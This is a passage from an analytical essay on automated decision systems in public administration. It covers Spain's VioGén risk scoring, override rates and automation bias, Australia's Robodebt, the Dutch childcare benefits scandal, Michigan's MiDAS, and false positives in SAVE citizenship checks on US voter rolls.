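The government withdrew the profiling system in 2019 because of a narrower legal problem. In *Wyrok z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r. Sygn. akt K 53/16* (2018), the Constitutional Tribunal had ruled unanimously against the provision that let the minister, rather than parliament, decide how job centres set the profiles, and so which personal data they used. The Tribunal let the provision remain in force for another twelve months. It also held that the constitution did not require a separate way to appeal against a profile.

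### Spanish police and domestic violence

Police in most of Spain use a system called VioGén to estimate whether a woman who has reported domestic violence will suffer it again. An officer works through a list of questions, such as whether the aggressor has shown controlling behaviour, and the software turns the answers into a risk level, which determines what protection she gets. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* adds that police repeat the assessment at intervals that depend on the level.

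Officers may change the risk level that VioGén computes, but they keep it in 95% of cases, according to Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*. Eticas, a Spanish foundation, repeatedly offered the interior ministry a free and confidential internal audit. The ministry never accepted, so Eticas carried out an external audit with an organisation for survivors of domestic violence. Of the women Eticas interviewed, 80% reported problems with VioGén and 35% knew their own risk level.

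Eticas concludes that the police are leaving the decision to an algorithm. That may be right, and individual cases illustrate the concern. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) describes Lobna Hemid, whom VioGén rated at low risk in Madrid in 2022. The police accepted the rating and sent her home without further protection. Her husband left custody the next day and killed her seven weeks later. BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* covers another death, in which the victim's former partner is the suspect.

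Such deaths alone do not show that officers deferred when they should not have. Suppose VioGén gave 10,000 women a low rating and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being killed. About ten of them would be killed even though every rating was accurate. To find automation bias in a particular case, an investigator would need to know whether the officer had information that contradicted the rating. The article about Hemid also says that VioGén has reduced repeat attacks overall. *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (The Star, 2025) reports that the government announced a major overhaul of VioGén in January 2025, after questions about its effectiveness.

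### Reading an override rate

| System | How often officials departed from the output | Rule for departing from it | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny County, reports labelled mandatory | 34% (De-Arteaga and colleagues) | A supervisor had to approve | The county fixed the fault and kept the tool |
| Douglas County | Teams changed only two decisions to fit the score (Eiermann and colleagues) | None, as the score was advisory | The county updated it |
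| Polish job centres | Just under 1% (AlgorithmWatch) or below 4% (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur) | The clerk had to give a justification | The government withdrew it in 2019 |
| VioGén | 5% (Eticas) | The officer could change the level | The government announced an overhaul in 2025 |

The figures are not enough to rank these systems from healthy scepticism to blind deference, because they do not show how often each system's scores were wrong or whether those were the scores officials overrode. In every row of the invented example below, officials decide 10,000 cases and override the score in 500, so they agree with it 95% of the time.

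| Score is right in | Where the 500 overrides fall | Wrong scores corrected | Right scores overturned | Right final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,500 cases | All on wrong scores | 500 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 9,500 cases | At random | 25 | 475 | 9,050 |
| 7,000 cases | All on wrong scores | 500 | 0 | 7,500 |
| 7,000 cases | At random | 150 | 350 | 6,800 |

The officials in the first row make no mistakes. Those in the second would get more cases right if they never overrode the score, which is right in 9,500 cases. Those in the third override only wrong scores, but they miss 2,500 other errors, and at least some of those misses may be due to automation bias.

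For a yes-or-no decision, the share of cases that officials get right is

A = s + o(2h − 1),

where s is the share of cases in which the score is right, o is the override rate and h is the share of overrides that fall on wrong scores. Overriding improves decisions only if h is above one half. An agency that publishes its override rate has given o and nothing else. (With three profiles or several risk levels, matters are worse, because an official can replace one wrong answer with another.)

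High agreement can also come from different habits. In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow interviewed street-level officials about how they used algorithmic tools. Most often they combined the tool with their own judgment, which Snow calls "artificing". Ignoring the tool was the second most common response, and simple deference was rare. This fits the American caseworkers well. But professionals may not like to admit in interviews that they defer to software, and some may not know that they do, like the pilots who remembered cues that had never appeared.

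To find out whether officials rely on a score sensibly, an agency would have to record their own judgment before they see the score, then the score itself, then the final decision. It would also have to keep the original answers whenever someone edits them, or it would miss officials changing answers to steer the score, as Polish clerks did. Finally, it would have to review a sample of files for evidence that the score was wrong.

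Outcomes are the hardest evidence to interpret. If police protect a woman whom the software rated at high risk and nobody attacks her, the rating may have been wrong or the protection may have worked. Comparing similar cases with and without the score, as in the bail trials, avoids much of this problem. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) found a natural experiment of this kind in a large American county, where a technical limitation meant that child-protection staff could see a risk score in their morning meetings but not in their afternoon ones.

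In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) report a randomised evaluation of 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. When supervisors received the score, children at the highest predicted risk were more likely to get services or enter foster care, while little changed for the rest. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no sign that racial gaps widened. Abuse may not have fallen as much as reports did, because a child who enters foster care also moves away from the neighbours and teachers who might have called the hotline.

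## Automated debts and fraud flags in Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan

Officials in Allegheny County and in Polish job centres could at least overrule the computer. During the 2010s, Australia and Michigan ran welfare systems that could determine that someone had been overpaid without any official reading the file. The Dutch tax authority had officials check suspicious files, but its software did not show why a file had been flagged. All three governments wrongly accused thousands of people and eventually had to pay compensation.

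### Income averaging in Australia

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran a scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid benefits. By law, these benefits depended on a person's earnings each fortnight, so that someone who lost a job would get help straight away. But the tax office had only the totals that employers reported, which could be a single figure for the whole financial year.

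The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out how the scheme turned these totals into debts:

1. The department took a person's employment income for the year from tax records.
2. It divided that income equally among the fortnights of the year.
3. It compared the average with the income that the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.
4. If the average was higher, it invited the person to prove that they had not under-reported their income.
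5. If the person failed to prove it, the department demanded money back.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, loses the job, and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. They earned A$26,000 over the year, so averaging assigns A$1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights. The system then treats that A$1,000 as undeclared income in every fortnight on benefits. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 (an invented rule, simpler than the real ones), the system calculates an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 over 13 fortnights. The scheme could add a 10% penalty, bringing the bill to A$6,435, even though the person owes nothing.

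The system often averaged income over whatever period of employment the employer had indicated. If the employer in the example had given the exact dates of the job, the system would have spread the A$26,000 over the 13 fortnights of work and found no debt. Averaging gives wrong results when the dates are too broad or when pay varies, and both are common among people who move in and out of casual jobs. Peter Whiteford, a professor who later gave expert evidence on the scheme, told ANU Reporter that he had warned about this in 2017 while thinking "they can't possibly have done that".

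The department had good evidence of the problem before the scheme began. In 2014 it compared averaged debts with debts that staff had worked out by hand, and just over 95% differed, according to a summary of the later inquiry's findings released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Averaging therefore could not establish what anyone owed. Some of the differences may have been small or in the person's favour, so the result doesn't mean that 95% of the people owed nothing.

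### What happened to the human checks

In July 2023 a Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes, a former judge, published its report on the scheme. The overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), explains that the department had used both data-matching and averaging before the scheme began. It had long compared its records with the tax office's, but it treated a mismatch only as a reason to look further. Each year, compliance officers reviewed the 20,000 or so files that looked most suspicious, contacted the people concerned and, if necessary, asked employers for exact pay dates. They used averaging only occasionally, often after the person had agreed that it matched what they had earned.

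Robodebt was meant to cover 866,857 mismatches from three financial years, which would have taken about 43 years at the old pace. The department planned for most cases to be handled online with no official involved, and it needed this to achieve the savings it had promised. The budget package that contained the scheme was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

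The person who received the letter now had to do the work that compliance officers used to do. Some had to prove what they had earned in particular fortnights up to five years earlier, although the department's website had said they only needed to keep payslips for six months, and some former employers had gone out of business. Others confirmed the yearly figure online because it was correct, with no warning that the system would average it and use it to raise a debt against them.

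Many people never replied, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40% made contact. The department was writing to former claimants at addresses that could be years out of date. Under the scheme, silence was a reason to go ahead. But if people who owe nothing are just as likely to miss a letter as people who owe money, a missing reply is no evidence of a debt. A mismatch with a 20% chance of being a real overpayment would still have a 20% chance after the deadline passed without a reply.

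Payment also did not prove that a debt was genuine. barnoldlaw (2022) reproduces evidence to a Senate inquiry from a person who paid in full "to get it over and done with". People who did not pay could lose part of their current benefits or their tax refund, and the department sent debt collectors after some of them.

Staff who were still involved had little room to disagree with the system. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* records that a long-serving benefits worker told a journalist in January 2017 that officers "are not allowed to check the results" against evidence that people or their employers had already supplied. The department called the worker's claims incorrect, but it had recognised the need for a manual check, which Holmes took as tacit confirmation that some of the concerns were valid. When the online system failed, the department brought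 in large numbers of short-term workers to handle enquiries. In most cases, then, no officer was involved who could have deferred to the system, and if the worker's account is right, officers who saw an error could not act on the evidence that exposed it. Robodebt is therefore poor evidence of automation bias, though it is often cited as a warning against trusting computers.

### The legal advice

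Simple trust in the computer does not explain senior officials' decisions either. In 2014 the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, consulted its own lawyers. They advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required actual fortnightly income. In February 2015 the social services minister, Scott Morrison, signed a briefing stating that the scheme would need new legislation. Cabinet approved the proposal it received the next month, which did not mention averaging and stated that the way the department assessed income would not change.

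Outside checks also failed. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme in 2017, social services officials gave a false account of how the 2014 advice related to it. The Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that a tribunal rejected averaging in numerous individual appeals. The department kept using it for everyone else. The scheme stopped only after the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised in September 2019 that aspects of it broke social security law.

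Holmes called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The inquiry heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. It also described public servants who had objected. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) notes that some felt silenced and left the public service.

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. In March 2026 that body found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by intentionally misleading the Department of Social Services in 2015 and the other by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four, and did not refer either of the two for prosecution because key admissions could not be used in a criminal court. The two officials knew about the legal problem and kept others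 from finding out, so automation bias does not explain their conduct.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents who use childcare can get a benefit that covers part of the cost. The tax authority pays it in advance and checks afterwards whether the parents were entitled to it. From 2013 the authority used a self-learning algorithm, which it called a risk classification model, to decide which applications to check. The algorithm scored each application by how likely it was to be incorrect, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores.

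One of the model's inputs was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". DutchNews' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021) reported Amnesty International's finding that this input gave applicants without Dutch nationality higher risk scores. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, had already concluded in 2020 that the tax authority's use of nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory. It also found that the tax authority had kept records of about 1.4 million people's dual nationality long after it should have deleted them. In 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

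Deleting the nationality field might not have solved the problem, because a self-learning model can pick up much of the same pattern from proxies. Amnesty's full report, *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), uses the term "proxy" for a seemingly neutral feature, such as a postcode, that correlates with nationality or ethnicity.

An official who received a high-scoring file had to review it by hand, but Amnesty International found that the system gave them no information about why the score was high. The caseworker with the employer's letter at least knew which payment the letter had to explain. The Dutch official had no specific suspicion to check, so they could only search the file for something wrong, and a year's worth of childcare contracts, invoices and bank statements was often incomplete.

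The amount a family had to repay depended on the law, not on the score. Suppose a family's childcare costs €12,000 a year. It gets €10,000 in benefit and should pay the other €2,000 itself, but can only show that it paid €1,500. A proportionate rule would have the family return a few hundred euros. The tax authority held that a family that had not paid its full share had no right to any benefit for that year, so it would reclaim the whole €10,000. Some families had to repay tens of thousands of euros over several years. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld this all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, when it ruled that the law allowed smaller repayments.

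Some officials may have deferred to the algorithm, assuming from a high score with no explanation that the software must have found something. It is impossible to say how many did without records of what they thought before and after seeing each file. But even an official who ignored the score would have applied the all-or-nothing rule to a missing €500. A more independent reviewer would have helped only families whose papers were in order, or whose gaps the reviewer was willing to overlook.

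Many families also came under suspicion without the algorithm. In 2017 the National Ombudsman reported on 232 families whose benefits the tax authority had stopped because they used a particular childminding agency. Investigators suspected the agency and treated its customers as a group. A parliamentary committee later questioned ministers and officials in public. Its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), found in December 2020 that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed the tax authority and ministers, parliament for writing such a harsh law, and the administrative courts for upholding it. The government resigned the following month, a few weeks before the survey in which Dutch civil servants were warier of algorithms than of consultants.

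Amnesty's publications differ on how large a part the model played. A press release, *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), describes racial profiling in the model's design and says that tens of thousands of parents were falsely accused "as a result". Amnesty's Dutch question-and-answer sheet, *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), calls the model a small but important part of the scandal. The second description fits the evidence better. The algorithm influenced whom officials investigated, in a discriminatory way, but it did not determine that a small gap in someone's paperwork should cost them a year's benefit.

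### Michigan's MiDAS

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, came closest to full automation. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency used it from October 2013 to find fraudulent claims for unemployment benefits. When the system found a discrepancy between a claim and other records, such as an employer's, it sent the person a questionnaire. If the person didn't answer in time, the system could record a finding of fraud by itself. It then added penalties of up to four times the disputed sum, and the state could take the money from people's wages and tax refunds.

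Fraud is a much more serious finding than overpayment because it requires intent. A mismatch between two records might come from a lie, a misunderstanding or an employer's typing error, and comparing the records by computer doesn't show which. Claimants in the lawsuit *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* described a calculation very like Robodebt's. They alleged that MiDAS spread a person's earnings evenly over a three-month quarter, so that somebody who worked for the first month and then truthfully reported no income appeared to have lied.

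As in Australia, failing to reply counted against people who might never have seen the question. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) describes a state audit which found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified people accused of fraud, so they could not appeal in time.

Published error rates for MiDAS range from 44% to 93%, mainly because they count different cases:

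- Open Minds gives an error rate of 92%, because only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld. People with a good case are more likely to appeal, so this probably overstates the rate for everyone.
- The University of Michigan (2024) uses a figure of 93%. It comes from the agency's first review, which covered about 22,000 cases that the computer had decided alone.
- Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017) reports on the full review, which covered 62,784 accusations against 49,910 people, and says that the agency reversed 85% of them.

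*Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (Robert Charette, IEEE Spectrum, 2018) breaks down the full review of fraud accusations by whether staff were involved. The computer decided 40,195 cases alone, and 85% of those findings were wrong. Staff had some involvement in the other 22,589, and 44% of those findings were wrong. These figures give an overall error rate of about 70%.

This is the closest any of the three scandals comes to comparing a machine alone with a machine and a person. It suggests that the human checks were worth having, but it was not an experiment, and the agency may have sent staff different cases, perhaps those with more evidence in the file. Even with staff involved, the procedure was still terrible, since it was wrong 44% of the time about whether someone had committed fraud. Automation bias may explain some of those errors, but staff may also have been working from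 the same one-sided records as the machine, with no reply from the person accused and no time to seek one.

Automation bias is not at issue in the other 40,195 cases. The state later acknowledged that it had failed to have anyone double-check the computer's conclusions (Bridge Michigan, 2024). The settlement of a federal lawsuit in early 2017 required the agency to make sure it had a basis for suspecting fraud before taking further action, according to the Detroit Free Press' *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* (2017).

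### Was the software to blame?

Many people who have studied these scandals blame politics and harsh laws for the damage, and think that blaming an algorithm lets politicians off too lightly. There is good evidence for this view. Robodebt came from a government that had promised to cut spending and a minister who said he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", although Holmes found that welfare fraud was minuscule. Michigan bought MiDAS after a recession in which unemployment reached 15.3% and the agency came to owe the federal government $3.8 billion, according to the University of Michigan. In the Netherlands, parliament wrote the law that the all-or-nothing rule relied on, and judges enforced the rule for years.

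The best evidence that Robodebt's faulty calculation did not depend on a computer comes from 2015, when the department ran a version of the scheme by hand before the online system was ready. Staff sent the letters and dealt with the replies, but if nobody answered, they still raised a debt by dividing the employer's annual figure evenly across 26 fortnights.

An official with a calculator can't apply a harmful rule several hundred thousand times. If staff can handle only 20,000 cases a year, the rule does limited harm, and complaints, appeals and doubts have time to reach someone who can change it. Automation also made it cheap to accuse people, and so worthwhile to accuse them on weak evidence. An agency has a reason to start with the strongest cases when each investigation takes an officer several hours, but if an accusation costs only the price of a letter, the agency can pursue every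 mismatch and leave the recipients to sort out which ones are real.

Automation also removed the people most likely to object. Compliance officers knew from reading files that a mismatch often had an innocent explanation, but under Robodebt they did not read most files. Losing their review may be the most important harm the software itself did in Australia and Michigan, and it has little to do with anyone's psychology.

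In Australia, politicians chose a bad rule and the software determined how many people it affected. In the Netherlands, the software had more effect on which families suffered losses than on how large each loss was. The software deserves the most blame in Michigan, where the law required proof of intent and the system recorded fraud without it, although even there someone in the agency had decided that nobody needed to check.

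The three cases needed different remedies. Training on omission and commission errors helped the students in the flight simulator, but it would not have helped an Australian officer who was not allowed to consult the evidence. Human review of every case would have helped somewhat in Michigan, but the Netherlands already had human reviewers. Dutch families needed a different repayment rule, and the reviewers needed to know why they had been given a file, which rules on human oversight try to ensure. An agency that blames automation bias for every disaster involving a computer will spend its money on training and leave the rules and staffing unchanged.

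### Redress and successor systems in 2026

Australia repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. Prime Minister Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, put the number of victims at more than 500,000. His figure is higher because many people had a debt but had not paid it. The government settled a first class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to begin. The settlement included A$112 million in compensation, but it came before the Royal Commission uncovered what officials knew.

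Claimants went back to court with the new evidence. On June 23, 2026, a Federal Court judge approved a further settlement of A$548.5 million, according to SBS News, *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). About 125,000 registered claimants will share A$475 million of it, an average of A$3,800 each. SBS News puts Robodebt's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, compared with the A$1.7 billion the whole budget package was supposed to save.

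The payments are due before the end of 2026, according to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. On September 17, the Senate passed a bill to protect them from tax and from benefit income tests, as OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) records. Without it, the government might have cut recipients' benefits because of the compensation. One dispute remained in late August, when Caulfield's *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (2026) reported that the company that financed the case was appealing over its own share.

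The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. Under it, people would have a clear way to seek a review, and independent experts would be able to examine the rules and algorithms. The report also recommended a body to monitor and audit such systems. These measures would make a similar scheme easier to detect, but officials, tribunal members and the press all noticed the problems with Robodebt, and the department still continued it for years.

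The Dutch government promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, but assessing the claims and further losses has taken years. The tax authority no longer uses the risk classification model. In May 2026 a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality* (2026).

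Michigan fought its case for longer. Grant Bauserman and other claimants sued the agency in 2015 (Michigan Attorney General, 2022). The state argued that they had no right to damages, but it lost in the Michigan Supreme Court in the summer of 2022. It then agreed to pay $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. Michigan Public (2022) noted that some people whom the state had wrongly accused would get nothing, because the settlement covered only people whose money the state first took after a certain date. The agency had separately announced $20.8 million in refunds in 2017.

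Michigan kept using MiDAS after the scandal. Michigan Capitol Confidential describes a state audit of the period from January 2020 to December 2022, in which the agency opened 2.1 million fraud investigations and closed most of them, partly using rules built into MiDAS. The agency had made no payments in nearly 80% of the roughly 800,000 cases still open. Some of those claims were surely fraudulent, since criminals targeted unemployment benefits heavily during the pandemic. But an honest claimant who goes unpaid is in much the same position as one already found guilty by computer, except that there is no decision yet to appeal.

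## Citizenship checks on American voter rolls

A risk score is plainly an estimate, but a government record listing someone as a foreigner looks like a fact. Since 2025, American states have checked tens of millions of registered voters against such records through a federal system called SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements). SAVE wrongly flags a very small share of citizens, but noncitizens on the rolls are so rare that, where researchers had good data, at least a fifth of the people it flagged turned out to be citizens.

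### How SAVE came to check voters

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs SAVE through its immigration service, USCIS. The system was created in 1987 to show whether immigrants qualified for benefits such as unemployment insurance. Election offices could also use it, but they rarely did. Friedman and Orey (2026) explain in *Evaluating How the USCIS SAVE System Performs in Practice* that each query cost money, covered only one person and required an immigration number issued by DHS. Election offices seldom have those numbers, and most people born as American citizens never get one.

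States don't usually ask for proof of citizenship when people register to vote. Applicants only have to declare, under penalty of perjury, that they are citizens. President Trump has long falsely claimed that millions of noncitizens are on the rolls, and in March 2025 he ordered DHS to give states free access to federal citizenship data. By late May the department had connected SAVE to Social Security records, which cover most Americans, and states could upload long lists of voters at once. ProPublica and The Texas Tribune reported that a USCIS official, David Jennings, said on a call with activists, "We tested it and deployed it to our users in two weeks."

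The government's lawyer in the Supreme Court, Sauer (2026), in *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court*, describes how a check works, and a judge's opinion in the appendix adds some details:

1. A state official uploads a spreadsheet with each voter's name, date of birth and Social Security number, or just the last four digits of the number.
2. SAVE looks for the voter in the Social Security Administration's master file, which includes a code for citizenship.
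3. If the code shows a citizen, SAVE reports this to the state, which need not do anything more.
4. If the code does not show a citizen, and either the state or Social Security has an immigration number for the voter, SAVE searches 16 more federal systems. If those do not confirm citizenship, an analyst reviews the case by hand.
5. If there is no immigration number, the automatic search ends and SAVE asks the state for more information.
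6. If SAVE still has not confirmed citizenship, the state has to ask the voter for proof.

### Why SAVE misreads naturalised citizens

An immigrant might get a Social Security number as a permanent resident in 2010 and become a citizen in 2019. New citizens do not have to report their new status to Social Security until they want a replacement card or claim a benefit, which may not happen until they retire. Social Security's master file can therefore list this person as a noncitizen for decades.

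DHS has records of who has become a citizen, but SAVE can search them only with an immigration number, which the state and Social Security may both lack. Campaign Legal Center's *What Is the SAVE System?* notes that many results therefore came from old Social Security data alone. A passport record would often confirm that a person is a citizen, but SAVE did not have passport data when Texas and Missouri first used it.

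Some citizens have no naturalisation record. According to The Washington Times (2026), USCIS says its most common mistakes include those about people who were born abroad as citizens but never obtained an official record of their citizenship, and people who immigrated as children and became citizens automatically through a parent.

DHS warned in internal documents from July and September 2025 that inaccuracies in Social Security's citizenship data could produce false results. By September, Texas had uploaded its entire voter roll.

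SAVE has a real chance of wrongly flagging naturalized citizens as noncitizens, but almost no chance of wrongly flagging people born in the United States. This disparity is easy to miss because SAVE runs the same search on everyone, and people often mistake that consistency for neutrality.

### One alarm in five

By the government's count, the rebuilt SAVE had confirmed more than 65 million voters in 26 states as citizens and flagged 28,635 as potential noncitizens. The flagged voters were about 0.044% of the total.

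The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, published the first systematic study of SAVE's accuracy on December 7, 2026. The Center found that SAVE flagged 0.018% of the voters it checked and that 22% of those flagged were citizens (Stella, 2026, *1 in 5 ‘potential noncitizens’ flagged by DHS database are citizens*). The Center thinks the true share of citizens is probably higher. The flag rate it found is less than half the government's, perhaps because the two counts cover different states and dates.

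The Center's figures imply that in a state with a million voters, SAVE would flag 180 people, about 40 of them citizens. It would wrongly flag about one voter in 25,000, but more than one flag in five would be wrong. A citizen wondering how likely SAVE is to flag them needs the first figure, but a clerk with a list of flagged voters needs the second, and would be badly misled by hearing that SAVE had treated 99.996% of voters correctly.

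The two figures differ so much because of the base rate, which here is the share of registered voters who are noncitizens. If SAVE flags n noncitizens and c citizens per million voters, the share of flags that are wrong is

c / (c + n).

| Noncitizens flagged, per million voters | Citizens flagged, per million voters | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 40 | 0.4% |
| 140 | 40 | 22% |
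| 26 | 40 | 61% |

SAVE makes the same number of mistakes about citizens in every row. The first row is an invented state where one voter in a hundred is a noncitizen and SAVE catches them all. In that state, a clerk could reasonably treat a flag as near proof. The second row uses the Center's figures, on the generous assumption that everyone who has not turned out to be a citizen is a noncitizen. The third uses the rate from an audit in Utah, which Friedman and Orey say found 27 noncitizens and another 25 likely ones among more than two million voter records. (The 40 mistakes are an assumption there, since the real number would depend on how many naturalised citizens live in Utah.)

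The average also doesn't show which voters bear the risk. If naturalised citizens were one in ten voters and accounted for all 40 mistakes, SAVE would wrongly flag one in 2,500 naturalised voters.

The finding that SAVE misidentified one in five voters as noncitizens applies only to voters it flagged, and it comes from four jurisdictions for which the Center had detailed data. Press reports sometimes apply the figure too broadly. Nissenbaum (2026), in *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable*, writes that SAVE misidentified at least one in five American voters as noncitizens, which would be 13 million of the 65 million voters in the government's count.

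SAVE can also cause trouble for citizens it does not flag. In early results that ProPublica reported, the system could not find another 3.1% of voters or needed more information about them. In a state with a million voters, that would be 31,000 people, compared with 180 flagged. A state that demanded documents from everyone SAVE could not confirm would burden many more citizens than one that demanded them only from flagged voters.

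None of these figures measures how many noncitizens SAVE misses. When SAVE confirms someone as a citizen, the state has no reason to look further, so a wrong confirmation would be hard to discover.

### Florida's felon list and Crosscheck

Two earlier attempts to clean voter rolls by computer used cruder matching and had similar problems. Before the 2000 presidential election, Florida hired a private company to find voters with felony convictions, who could not legally vote there. State officials wanted the company to accept rough matches, such as surnames that shared 80% of their letters, and the list had about 58,000 names. In Miami-Dade County, about one name in seven was a mistake, according to the US Commission on Civil Rights. Some county supervisors refused to use the list, including Linda Howell of Madison County, who had received a letter calling her a felon.

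The Palm Beach Post later found that counties had wrongly removed at least 1,100 eligible voters. George W. Bush won Florida by 537 votes, but nobody knows how many of the 1,100 would have voted, or for whom, so these figures don't prove that the list decided the election.

Interstate Crosscheck, a program run by Kansas, compared the rolls of participating states to find people registered in more than one. It matched first name, last name and date of birth, which are not enough to identify a person reliably in a large country. If 10,000 voters were called John Smith and their birth dates were spread evenly over 60 years, around 2,300 pairs of them would share a birth date by chance, since there would be about 50 million pairs and about 21,900 possible dates.

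In *One Person, One Vote* (2020), Sharad Goel and colleagues estimated that about one voter in 4,000 cast two ballots in the 2012 presidential election, and said that small errors in the records might make even this figure too high. They found that one suggested strategy, canceling the older of two registrations with the same name and birth date, could impede about 300 legitimate votes for each double vote it prevented.

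SAVE searches by Social Security number as well as name, so it is much less likely to confuse people who share a name. Its usual mistake is to rely on an outdated record for the right person. Outdated records had already caused harm in Texas, which in 2019 abandoned a search for noncitizens based on state data after wrongly flagging thousands of citizens, many of them naturalised.

### Why the error estimates disagree

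USCIS told Congress that SAVE's accuracy fell from 99% in 2024 to 98% in 2025, and it cut its target from 99% to 97%. The Washington Times reports that these figures cover only manual reviews and measure how often staff verified records correctly. They are compatible with the Center's 22%. Most voters never reach a manual review, and according to the judge, SAVE's automatic search ends without sending the case to staff if a possible noncitizen has no immigration number. The official figure may therefore leave out many of the people most at risk from old Social Security data.

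Election offices' estimates of SAVE's error rate differ mainly in how they treat people who do not answer. In Denton County, Texas, SAVE flagged 84 voters, and the county got clear answers about 26 of them. Twelve proved that they were citizens. The other 14 had marked on their registration forms that they were not citizens, but election workers had registered them anyway. SAVE was wrong about 14% of the voters it flagged if the remaining 58 are all noncitizens, and about 83% if they are all citizens. Both extremes are unlikely, but newspapers usually print only the lower figure.

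The same problem affects the results for Texas as a whole. In October 2025, SAVE flagged 2,724 of the state's 18 million registered voters. ProPublica and The Texas Tribune, using data from 97 counties, found that more than 5% of the flagged voters had turned out to be citizens. By September 2026, the state's own review had put the number at 578, or 21%, according to the press release quoted in Raw Story's *Extreme errors plague red state's effort to smoke out noncitizen voters* (2026). The rate rose because officials had looked harder, not because SAVE had become less accurate.

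SAVE may even have improved. Texas could confirm that 506 of the 578 were citizens because SAVE had since gained passport data. If SAVE had contained that data from the start, it would have flagged 2,218 people, including the other 72 known citizens (about 3%). That share is again a minimum, but it suggests that the current version makes fewer mistakes than the one Texas first used.

Contreras (2026), in *Texas and feds announce noncitizen voting charges against seven people*, reports that Texas referred 117 people for investigation related to noncitizen voting. The other 2,029 people identified in the state's search were not necessarily citizens, though some critics of the search treated them as if they were. Some may have been noncitizens who were on the rolls, perhaps through an office error like those in Denton County, but never voted. The administration often blurs the difference between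 being registered and voting. The Homeland Security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, has spoken of 250,000 noncitizen voters, but PolitiFact points out that the department's data does not show whether registered noncitizens ever cast a ballot.

### What Missouri and Texas did with the lists

Missouri at first seemed more careful than Texas, because it checked only about 6,000 voters whom it had some reason to doubt. In early November 2025, USCIS warned Missouri and four other states that some of the people SAVE had flagged were citizens, and sent corrected results. The Missouri secretary of state's office then sent lists of flagged voters to the counties. It promised to verify the names, but told local officials to block those voters from voting in the meantime.

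In January 2026 the state issued shorter lists. St. Louis County's list fell from 691 names to 133, so at least 81% of the original flags were wrong. Boone County's fell from 74 to 33. The state told counties to restore the voters who were no longer on the lists.

Checking only doubtful voters should raise the share of flags that are right, because a larger share of the people checked will be noncitizens. Missouri's results were much worse than those in the Center's study, which may be partly due to how the state chose the voters to check. If it doubted people because old records listed them as foreigners, it selected the naturalised citizens whom SAVE was most likely to wrongly flag. SAVE's agreement with the state's records would then not confirm that these people were noncitizens, because both sources relied on the same old information.

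The threshold formula for the fraud score gives a rough test of Missouri's order. At most 19% of the people on St. Louis County's first list were noncitizens, so suspending everyone on it made sense only if wrongly suspending a citizen was less than a quarter as bad as leaving a noncitizen on the roll for a few more weeks. With the Center's figures, suspension would be justified if wrongly suspending a citizen was less than about 3.5 times as bad. But the lists were short and the counties had the registration forms, so officials could have checked the flagged voters before suspending anyone. When Secretary of State Denny Hoskins was asked whether it was a problem to bar voters before verifying the results, he said that was a "good point".

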